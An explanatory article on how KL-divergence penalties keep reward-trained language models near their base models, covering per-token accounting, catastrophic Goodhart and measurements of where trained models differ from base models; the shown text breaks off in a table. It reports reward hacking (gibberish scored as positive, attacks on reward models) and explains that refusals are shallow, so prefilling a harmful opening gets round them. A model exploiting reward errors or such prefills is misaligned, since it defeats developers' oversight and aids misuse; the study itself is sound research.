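# How KL divergence from a base model is spread over a response, and why degenerate text can cost little of it

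## How a reward-trained model is held near its base model

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in training many language models. The model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training raises the probability of responses like those that scored well. No scoring procedure captures everything people want from a text, so developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the model they started with. They usually measure this movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. Developers total the divergence over a whole response, but each token contributes to it, and some tokens can contribute much more than others.

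### Base model and policy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a response, software draws one token from this next-token distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The response ends when the software draws a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it.

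The base model is the predictive model from which developers measure divergence. It may have had only pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text, or some fine-tuning as well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a model with only pretraining produces a plausible continuation of a web page but a poor answer to a question. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar.

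The policy is the model that reinforcement learning trains, treated as a probability distribution over responses. In the simplest setup, it starts as a copy of the base model, so the KL divergence between them is initially zero.

### Rewards and how they go wrong

The reward may come from a second model trained to predict which of several responses a person would prefer, or from a mechanical check, such as whether the final answer to a sum is right. Training with the second kind of reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Either way, the policy can learn to score well without doing what the designers wanted, which is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes it as exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model associates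 length with quality, so the language model learns to produce long explanations.

Reward training can produce text much worse than padded text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from novels. The reward came from a classifier trained to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. Without a penalty for divergence from the base model, the model wrote almost the same gibberish after every passage printed in the paper, a run of words like "instantly" and "easily" with exclamation marks. The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for variety only made the gibberish vary a little more.

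A better reward would solve only part of the problem. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if one response has the highest reward, the policy with the highest expected reward always writes that response, even when the reward perfectly records human preferences. Expected reward alone gives no value to the range of things the base model could write.

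### KL divergence and its direction

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy produces response y to some prompt, and ρ(y) for the probability that the base model produces it. The KL divergence from policy to base is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / ρ(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. In words, let the policy write many responses, take the log of how much more probable each is under the policy than under the base model, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability, and ten nats to a factor of about 22,000. A single response can have a negative log ratio, if the base model gives it the higher probability, but the average is never below zero.

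This formula is not symmetric in the two models. If the base model writes some response once in a thousand tries and the policy writes it half the time, the log ratio is log 500, or 6.2 nats. That ratio applies to half of the policy's responses, so this one response contributes 3.1 nats. If everything else stays in proportion, the whole divergence is about 2.8 nats. If the two probabilities are swapped, the log ratio is −6.2 nats, but it applies to only one in a thousand of the policy's responses, so the contribution is −0.006 nats. When the lost probability is spread in proportion over all the other responses, the whole divergence is about 0.69 nats, and dropping the response altogether would barely increase it. But when the policy makes a rare response common, the divergence grows without limit the rarer that response is under the base model.

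Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this is the direction of KL divergence one would want for safety. If a bad outcome is impossible under the base model, it stays impossible under any policy whose KL divergence is finite. Real language models give nearly every string of tokens some small probability, so in practice the protection discourages bad outcomes without ruling them out. How strongly it discourages them depends on the base model's probabilities.

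### A penalty or a budget

The common way to use the measure is as a KL penalty. Training then aims at the highest value of

(expected reward) − β × KL(π ‖ ρ),

where β is a weight that the developers choose. Korbak and colleagues describe β as setting how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the base model. The figures in Ziegler and colleagues make this concrete. They scaled their reward so that its standard deviation over the starting model's responses was 1, and they used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Ten nats of divergence therefore had to earn a full standard deviation of reward in the first task and about a third of one in the second.

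Under the best possible policy for this objective, each response's probability is its probability under the base model multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward, and rescaled so that the total is 1. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by about 22,000. The formula depends on the base model only through the probability of the whole response.

*Sequence Tutor* (2016), by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, proposed training a sequence model for reward "while keeping close to the original" one, with closeness measured by KL divergence over entire sequences. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied this KL penalty to pretrained language models with rewards learned from human choices. They used it to preserve some randomness in the output and to keep the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their story-continuation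 tasks, the penalty was also part of the specification, because the human judges rated only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The alternative to a penalty is a KL budget, a cap on the divergence of a whole response or episode. Divergence within the cap is not penalized, and the cap cannot be exceeded however high the reward. The two methods are closely related in theory. *ARES* (2025), a paper on how long models should reason, derives a KL penalty as the counterpart of a problem with a fixed budget. In practice they can behave differently. Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant penalty and could not find a workable β. Once their agent discovered a strategy with enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a β large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They instead built the limit into the network, so that the policy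 could not exceed 10 nats per episode in some runs and 20 in others.

Ziegler and colleagues had earlier set a target divergence of 6, 8 or 10 nats in some experiments. A controller raised β by up to 2% per update when divergence was above the target and lowered it when divergence was below. They did this because, with a fixed β, runs that differed only in their random seed could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare.

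Not every current model is trained with a KL penalty. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still had one in 2026. The reference model is usually one already fine-tuned on example instructions and answers, rather than a raw pretrained model. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that many RLVR recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty, as do the recipes for GLM-5 and recent Kimi models. In a project on agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and collaborators found that a small KL term made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. Cohen and colleagues' 2024 statement that all cutting-edge language models are KL-regularised to a purely predictive model therefore no longer holds. The arithmetic of the penalty still matters where developers use one, and wherever anyone reads a low KL figure as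 a sign that a model has changed little.

### The sum over tokens

Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the log ratio for a response is a sum over its tokens. Averaging that sum over the policy's responses gives the chain rule, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state for responses of varying length:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = E [ Σₜ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ ρ(· | sₜ) ) ].

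Here sₜ is the prompt together with the text before position t, and E is the average over responses that the policy writes. Each term inside the sum is a per-token KL, the divergence between the two next-token distributions at one position. The divergence of the whole is the expected total of these terms. (Training code has to estimate this total from samples, and some code works with an average per token instead, which changes what it charges for.)

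The policy π's divergence from the base model ρ, KL(π ‖ ρ), is averaged over text that the policy writes. Even a large disagreement between the two models adds nothing to the divergence if it occurs only after an opening that the policy never writes. As Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, reversing the divergence to KL(ρ ‖ π) changes the text as well as the ratio, since the sum then runs over positions in text that the base model writes.

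The end-of-sequence token also contributes to the KL divergence. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) includes the probability of stopping as a factor in the probability of every string. An unusually early stop therefore adds to the divergence as any other unusual token does, but no tokens follow it to add more. In an empty response, the end-of-sequence token is the only one that can contribute.

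As a toy example of the rule, suppose the vocabulary is "yes", "no" and "stop", where "stop" is the end-of-sequence token, and responses are limited to two tokens. The table lists probabilities in the order yes / no / stop.

| Text so far | Base model | Policy | Per-token KL (nats) | Share of policy's responses that reach this point | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 | 2.46 | 1.00 | 2.46 |
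| "no" | 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "yes" | 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.80 / 0.10 | 1.46 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The total is 2.53 nats, and summing over whole responses gives the same figure. Every response that begins with "no" is 18 times as probable under the policy as under the base model. These responses make up 90% of the policy's output, so they contribute 0.90 × log 18, or 2.60 nats. The three responses that begin with "yes" are less probable under the policy and together subtract 0.07 nats. An immediate "stop" has the same probability under both models and adds nothing.

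Nearly all of the KL divergence comes from the first token, where the base model commonly writes "yes" and the policy commonly writes "no". After "no", both models have the same next-token distribution and write "no" again nine times in ten, so the repetition adds no KL. The third row has a large per-token KL, but it adds little to the total because the policy seldom reaches that point.

A limit on the total KL divergence does not determine where in a response a policy will diverge from the base model, or what kind of text it can produce within that limit. Suppose the limit is 10 nats for a response of 250 tokens. A policy could diverge by 0.04 nats at every position, which would change its word choice slightly throughout. Or it could use all 10 nats on the first token, by always opening with one that the base model would choose about once in 22,000 tries, and then follow the base model exactly.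 Both policies would incur the same KL penalty, but their responses may have little in common, since the rest of the second policy's response depends on what the base model tends to write after such an odd beginning.

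## What it costs to make a response take a given course

Let A be any kind of response that a reader could recognise once it is finished, such as an empty response, a refusal, or a solution that gives 7 as the final answer, and let p be the probability that the base model's response is of kind A. The smallest KL divergence at which a policy can produce A every time depends only on p. The policy that uses all 10 nats on an odd first token is one example of this rule, which also applies to outcomes that take many tokens to settle.

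### The price of an outcome

The cheapest policy that always produces A is the base model conditioned on A. One could imitate it by drawing responses from the base model, throwing away those outside A and keeping the first one inside. This divides the old probability of each response in A by p and reduces the probability of every other response to zero. Every response the policy writes is therefore 1/p times as probable as it was under the base model, so

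KL = ln(1/p).

No other policy that always produces A has a lower divergence. Write ρ_A for the conditioned base model and π for any policy that writes only responses in A. Since ρ(y) = p × ρ_A(y) for each of those responses,

KL(π ‖ ρ) = ln(1/p) + KL(π ‖ ρ_A).

The last term is zero if π is the conditioned base model and positive otherwise. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the same result for right-or-wrong rewards, with A as the set of right answers.

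Forcing an outcome that the base model produces one time in ten takes 2.3 nats of KL divergence, and each further tenfold drop in probability adds another 2.3. A one-in-a-thousand outcome takes 6.9 nats, and a one-in-a-million outcome takes 13.8. A budget of 10 nats is enough to force any outcome as rare as that odd first token, about 1 in 22,000, and the 20-nat cap in some of Cohen and colleagues' runs would be enough for one of about 1 in 485 million.

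The divergence needed to make a policy always give a certain kind of response depends on the total probability of that kind under the base model, which can be far higher than the probability of any one response in it. A particular 250-token answer might have a base probability of e⁻³⁰⁰, so a policy that always recited it would have a divergence of 300 nats. Always answering in the same style could require only a fraction of a nat, if most of the base model's responses already have that style. Removing an uncommon behaviour requires even less. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. If 1% of the base model's responses contain a curse, conditioning on the other 99% produces a divergence of 0.01 nats.

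A policy may also produce A only part of the time. If it does so with probability q, the cheapest way is to keep the base model's proportions within A and outside it, and to change only the split between the two. The cost is then the KL divergence between two outcomes:

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

| Base probability of A | Cost if q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
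| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.76 | 5.89 | 6.91 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 6.21 | 12.11 | 13.82 |

A policy can produce an outcome a tenth of the time when the base model produces it one time in a thousand, making it a hundred times as common, and its KL divergence from the base model can be as low as 0.37 nats. A policy with a low average KL can therefore still occasionally write a response that the base model would hardly ever write.

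These figures are minimums, and a policy's KL divergence from the base model can easily be higher. In the toy example with "yes", "no" and "stop", beginning with "no" nine times in ten required a divergence of at least 2.38 nats. The policy's divergence was 2.53 nats because it also changed the balance between "yes" and "stop" and what followed "yes".

### Where in the response the cost falls

Write V(s) for the probability that the base model, continuing from text s, will end up with a response in A. Before the first token V equals p, and at the end of any response in A it equals 1. By Bayes' rule, the conditioned policy gives the next token a the probability

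ρ(a | s) × V(s followed by a) / V(s).

The log ratio at that token is therefore ln V after the token minus ln V before it, which is the log of the factor by which the token multiplies the base model's chance of ending in A. When these log ratios are added along a response, every intermediate V cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is ln 1 − ln p, or ln(1/p), for each response the policy writes as well as on average. If a token makes A less likely, its log ratio is negative, and the log ratios of the other tokens in that response must add up to more than ln(1/p).

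Suppose that A is the one-word response "Sorry". The base model starts a response with "Sorry" 1 time in 50, and after "Sorry" it ends the response immediately 1 time in 20, so its chance of producing A is 1 in 1,000. Forcing the first token to be "Sorry" raises this chance to 1 in 20 and adds ln 50, or 3.9 nats, to the KL divergence. Forcing the end-of-sequence token next raises the chance to 1 and adds ln 20, or 3.0 nats, for a total of 6.9. If the two probabilities were swapped, the second token would add more than the first, but the total would be the same.

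The same 6.9 nats can fall in different places. Suppose a policy must give 7 as the answer to a long calculation, and the base model gives 7 once in a thousand tries whatever working it has written. V stays at 0.001 throughout the working, so the conditioned policy matches the base model for hundreds of tokens, and all 6.9 nats fall at the answer. Suppose instead that A is a rule of style that each of 250 tokens must obey, and that the base model's tokens obey it independently with probability 0.973. The chance that all 250 obey it is again about 1 in 1,000, but the divergence is spread evenly, at about 0.028 nats per token.

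The policy uses its KL budget on the tokens that decide the outcome, wherever they fall in the response. These will often come early, if the first few words settle what kind of response follows, but how often has to be measured. Once V has reached 1, the conditioned policy follows the base model exactly and adds no more KL, however long the response goes on. This is why repeating "no" in the toy example adds no KL.

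### What the policy does under a penalty

With a KL penalty the policy need not produce any particular outcome. In symbols, the best policy for the penalised objective, already described in words, is

π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Substituting this into the objective gives

(expected reward) − β KL(π ‖ ρ) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second term is zero when π equals π\* and reduces the objective otherwise, so π\* is the unique optimum. The penalised reward therefore measures, up to constants, how far a policy is from the optimum. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this identity to justify comparing training methods by penalised reward alone.

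If the reward depends only on whether the response is in A, with a gain of Δ for being in A, the formula reduces to

log-odds of A under π\* = ln[p/(1 − p)] + Δ/β.

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the weight Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the best policy produces A 2% of the time if A scores 0.3 standard deviations better than other responses. That share rises to 13% for an advantage of 0.5, 50% for 0.69 and 96% for 1. A moderate advantage in reward is therefore enough to make a rare kind of response almost all of what the policy produces. With β = 0.03, their weight for Reddit posts, A reaches 50% at an advantage of 0.21.

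The same β can have very different effects on different base models. Dymetman calculates the β that gives right answers 90% of the time when a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. This β is 0.23 for a base model that is right 10% of the time and 0.45 for one that is right half the time. A base model that is right 90% of the time needs no reward. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the target share of right answers and calculate β from it, which requires an estimate of the base model's success rate.

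With a right-or-wrong reward, the optimal policy approaches the conditioned base model as β shrinks, so its divergence from the base model never exceeds ln(1/p), however weak the penalty. This bound does not hold for a graded reward, because a smaller β keeps shifting probability towards the better responses within A.

The formula also applies to single decisions. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026), a paper on language-model agents, gives the optimal probability of an action as its probability under the reference model, multiplied by the exponential of the action's long-term value divided by the penalty weight. Long-term value includes future reward and the penalties for later divergence. If all possible next tokens lead to the same value, the optimal policy keeps their reference-model probabilities. As with the conditioned policy, divergence appears only where the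 choice of token affects what follows.

### The optimum as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the penalised optimum as an application of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, which gives the probability of each response before accounting for the reward. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence that y is the kind of response the developers want. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, π\*.

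To make the correspondence exact, they set β = 1, assume rewards are never positive, and treat exp(r(y)) as the probability that response y is satisfactory. For example, if the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then π\* is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

In these terms, the two-outcome formula adds evidence to prior log-odds. An outcome with prior odds of about 1,000 to 1 against it needs 6.9 nats of evidence to reach even odds, while one that the base model produces a tenth of the time needs 2.2. When two responses have the same reward, the policy keeps the base model's relative odds between them, even if the less likely one is better.

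How much weight the prior deserves is open to dispute. Korbak and colleagues' objection to always writing the single best response assumes that the base model's variety is worth keeping. But someone who wants ten varied answers could put variety into the reward, and it is not obvious that web text has the right amount of it. The case for staying near the base model is stronger when the reward is likely to be wrong in places, or when the model is meant to predict text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why average reward has been found to grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence during training, and that it gives little guidance on choosing β.

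The Bayesian reading helps distinguish two kinds of failure. The posterior may be a bad target because the reward doesn't match what people want, or training may fail to reach the posterior. The ln(1/p) figure for the KL divergence assumes that training reaches it.

### How close training comes to the cheapest policy

To condition on A, a network has to compute at every token how likely each continuation is to lead to A. Dymetman argues that language models often cannot represent these probabilities exactly, and that a weak penalty then makes them concentrate on a few valid responses instead of keeping the base model's full range. Memorising one valid response token by token is much easier for a network than spreading probability over all of them in the right proportions.

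Dymetman illustrates this with a model so small that every quantity can be computed. It writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is right if its first and last tokens match. The base model is right about 35% of the time, so the conditioned policy would have a KL divergence of 1.05 nats from it. But the trained policy's last token can depend only on the middle one. At β = 0.2 the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one sequence. Since there are 27 possible sequences and the base model was only mildly uneven across them, always writing the same one gives a divergence of roughly 3 nats, about three times the minimum. Dymetman says the general argument is qualitative, and a large model is far less restricted than this one.

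Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning does lean towards policies with low KL from the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. At matched accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning moved the model less than supervised training on fixed answers. They measured KL from this instruction-tuned model and averaged over its outputs, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained policy's outputs. They argue that reinforcement learning moves the model less because it draws its examples from the policy itself, so it mostly reweights responses that the starting model already gives a reasonable probability. They prove convergence to the policy of least KL only in a simplified setting.

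Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small image task in which they could calculate the fully accurate policy with the lowest KL divergence from the base model. The network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. A network trained directly on the labels that minimized KL divergence forgot less of an earlier task than one trained by reinforcement learning. Forgetting closely followed KL divergence in this experiment, so reinforcement learning had probably come near the minimum without reaching it.

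Mu and colleagues compared a trained policy directly with the penalised optimum. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on small web tasks in which each action was one token, so they could compute every probability exactly. Training reduced the squared error between the model's action preferences and the optimal ones by 69% to 90%. This check isn't possible for long free-form responses, where ln(1/p) is safest read as a lower bound on a trained policy's KL divergence from the base model.

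### When a small divergence allows unlimited reward

The other kind of failure comes from the reward. The formula for π\* requires Z to be finite, which it always is if rewards have an upper limit. If rewards have no upper limit and very high ones are not rare enough under the base model, Z is infinite and the objective has no maximum.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward, or proxy, as the sum of a response's true quality and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e⁻ᵃˣ for every a > 0. Their first theorem is that if the base model's reward is heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, however small, some policy has an average reward above that level and a KL divergence from the base model below that limit.

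The proof uses the formula for the KL divergence between two-outcome distributions. Let A be the set of responses that score above some threshold t. Suppose the base model produces a response in A with probability p, and the policy does so with a small probability q. This adds at least about q × t to the average reward and about q ln(q/p) to the KL divergence. As t rises, p falls, but if the reward has a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t. The policy can therefore keep the same gain in average reward by lowering q as t rises, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

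Suppose the chance of a base-model response scoring above x is 1/x³. A policy could raise the share of responses scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which would add about 15 to the average reward and require a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the share scoring above a million from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 would also add about 15, but require only 0.0003 nats. If the chance were e⁻ˣ, which is a light tail, raising either share to the same level would add about 10 to the average reward and require about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that under light tails a limit on KL divergence always limits the average reward, and that the possible gain approaches zero as the limit does.

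To apply the theorem to language models, they reweight whole responses according to reward and derive next-token probabilities from the reweighted distribution. By the chain rule, the per-token divergences add up to the same small divergence as for whole responses. If true quality is light-tailed and only the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without limit while average quality stays near the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

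The theorem shows that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that whether training finds them depends on how training proceeds, and training would first have to sample the extreme responses. A model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its reward cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but the result still matters in practice if rewards follow a heavy tail up to very large values. A bounded reward, such as a right-or-wrong check, rules the problem out.

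### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's text were close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were also light-tailed.

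Because random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, the researchers also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, but its log-probability under the Llama chat model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched the chat model would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 in average reward. With the same divergence, a policy could always produce an outcome that has a probability of about 1 in 600,000 under the chat model. This is strong evidence that this sequence does not offer a large reward gain at low divergence, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also do not strictly guarantee that the error within them is light-tailed.

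In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserves the ranking of responses. They trained a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on these rewards with a KL penalty and scored its output with a stronger reward model not used in training. As the policy diverged, the training reward kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed.

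The collapse did not occur when they replaced KL with Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm and so gives much more weight to a few responses that have become vastly more likely. In the 1/x³ example, the first change produces 0.15 nats of KL but 11.5 nats of Rényi divergence of order 2. However, Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, and β was 1 in all the runs, so some of the improvement may have come from a stronger penalty. Rényi divergence also offers no extra protection against a behaviour that the policy adopts every time, since conditioning on A gives a divergence of ln(1/p) by either measure.

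In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues found heavier tails without adding them by hand. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by passing it raw token numbers without the prompt, a method known to produce high scores for nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. Although the set-up deliberately favoured the attacker, the result suggests that tests on ordinary text may not predict the tails that appear once a policy starts exploiting a reward model.

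A reward can also fail when its error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed error, true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, but only if the error is independent of quality. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but is large only for middling responses. Almost all of the highest proxy scores then go to middling responses, because only their scores are noisy enough to reach that high. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise finds that errors among the highest-scoring responses cause most of the harm. With such errors, results can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as it grows.

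*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) shows that selecting responses by a reward model's score can reduce accuracy with little KL divergence. The researchers drew up to 1,024 responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, on a scale from 0 to 1. (The paper calls some of these reward distributions heavy-tailed, meaning that many responses score near the top of the scale. This is a different property from the one in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.) On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, accuracy at first improved with the number of responses but then typically declined, while the reward model's score kept rising. Choosing the best of 1,024 responses makes any given response at most 1,024 times as probable as before, so the KL divergence was at most 6.9 nats.

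## Where trained models differ from their base models, token by token

To measure per-token KL, researchers give the same text to two models and compare their next-token distributions at each position. The chain rule averages over responses that the policy writes, so only a measurement on the policy's own responses shows how its KL divergence from the base model is spread over tokens. Some of the best-known measurements use other text, and some use a measure other than KL.

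### Refusals in two chat models

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied the pretrained models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and their chat versions, which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. On a benchmark of 330 such requests, the Llama chat model began its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

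The base models could already finish a refusal that someone else had begun. On their own, they gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the requests, as judged by GPT-4. When Qi and colleagues began each response with "I apologize, but I cannot" and had the base model write the rest, these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. When the opening was only "I apologize", both rates were still about 14%.

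These rates give a rough idea of how much KL refusing requires. The Llama base model produced a harmless response 31.4% of the time, so a policy that always did so would need an average divergence of at least ln(1/0.314), or 1.2 nats. For Gemma the figure is 1.9 nats. The true minimum is somewhat higher, because the base models answer some requests harmfully more often than others. After "I apologize, but I cannot", the chance of a harmless response is already about 98% for Llama and 99% for Gemma, and raising it to certainty would add only 0.02 and 0.01 nats respectively. Almost all the KL needed to avoid a harmful answer therefore comes from the tokens where the response departs from what the base model would usually write.

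The chat models probably diverged by more than this minimum, because they nearly always refused, and in a few fixed phrases, while a base model's harmless responses also include evasions and irrelevant text. Those phrases added more KL the less often the base models would have used them.

Qi and colleagues also had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 requests, then measured the KL from each chat model to its base model at each token of those answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the KL was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. The researchers concluded that most of the KL divergence produced by safety training is in the first few tokens.

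### What the choice of text changes

Qi and colleagues measured per-token KL on harmful answers that the chat models hardly ever write. The KL at the first token is still a term in the chat model's total, because both models are conditioned only on the request at that point. From the second token on, the measurements cover positions that the chat model seldom reaches, so these positions contribute almost nothing to its KL divergence from the base model.

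The measurement does not include the chat model's own refusals. Qi and colleagues quote one that is 325 tokens long. If the chat model words the rest of such a refusal differently from the base model, the later tokens could together add more KL than the opening does. The experiment with prefilled openings shows that the base model would also continue refusing, but not that it would use the same words.

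The measurement is better evidence of how little safety training changed the models' behaviour once a harmful answer had started. Such a model is generally easier to misuse for anyone who can influence how its response begins.

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the responses used in training. People who write example responses do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and reinforcement learning scores only the responses that the policy generates. If the policy always opens with a refusal, training has no harmful openings to correct, and such openings add nothing to the KL penalty. The base model conditioned on harmlessness would switch to a harmless continuation after a harmful opening wherever a harmless ending was still possible, but a trained policy can do equally well on the penalised objective without learning to do so.

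In one experiment, Qi and colleagues did measure KL on a trained model's own responses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tracked its divergence from the original chat model as it began to refuse less. The divergence was again much larger on the first few tokens than on later ones. This properly breaks down a KL divergence by token, although the training was supervised and the reference model was itself a chat model.

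An early peak can also appear without any training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B with a copy of itself that had safety instructions in its prompt. It measured a symmetric form of KL on responses to 500 harmful requests, which the model had written without those instructions. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after the 30th. It was especially large at words such as "Sure" and "Here" and at formatting marks that begin a structured answer. The comparison involved no reward or penalty, so the early peak probably has more to do with how responses to such requests unfold, since the opening words largely determine whether the model will comply.

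### Mathematics models trained with verifiable rewards

The clearest measurements on a policy's own responses come from mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B with two models that other groups had trained from it by RLVR. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other, SimpleRL, with GRPO, which typically has one. Both methods sample a group of answers to each problem and raise the probability of answers that score above the group's average.

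Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Meng and colleagues compared the trained model's next-token distribution with the base model's at every position. The difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

On average, the difference was largest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. But individual responses seldom followed this pattern, and large differences appeared sporadically throughout. A refusal is mostly settled by its first words, while a long calculation can apparently go right or wrong at many points.

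The tokens where the models differed were often ordinary function words or words about reasoning, while the models mostly agreed on digits and operators. The word alone does not determine whether they differ. "The" was among the most frequent tokens where they differed, but they agreed at most of its occurrences.

Training seldom introduced tokens that were very unlikely under the base model. Where the two models clearly differed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. A token with a base probability of at least 1% has a log ratio of at most 4.6 nats, so the divergence of these models seems to come from many moderate changes, unlike that of the imaginary policy that used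 all 10 nats on its first token.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence and nats

It would be natural to read these percentages as saying that 2% or 17% of the tokens account for nearly all of the KL. They do not say this, because they count positions, and because Meng and colleagues measured the difference at each position by Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. To calculate it, average the two distributions, take the KL divergence from each of them to that average, and take the mean of the two results:

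JS(π, ρ) = ½ KL(π ‖ m) + ½ KL(ρ ‖ m), where m = ½(π + ρ).

JS divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even when one model gives a token zero probability and the other doesn't. Meng and colleagues needed a measure that handles this case because they removed the least likely tokens from each distribution, as their software did when sampling. They found similar sparsity when they estimated the full distributions instead.

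The upper limit hides the size of large changes. Suppose that at some position the policy always writes one particular token. The two measures then depend on how likely the base model was to write it:

| Base probability of the token | KL (nats) | JS divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
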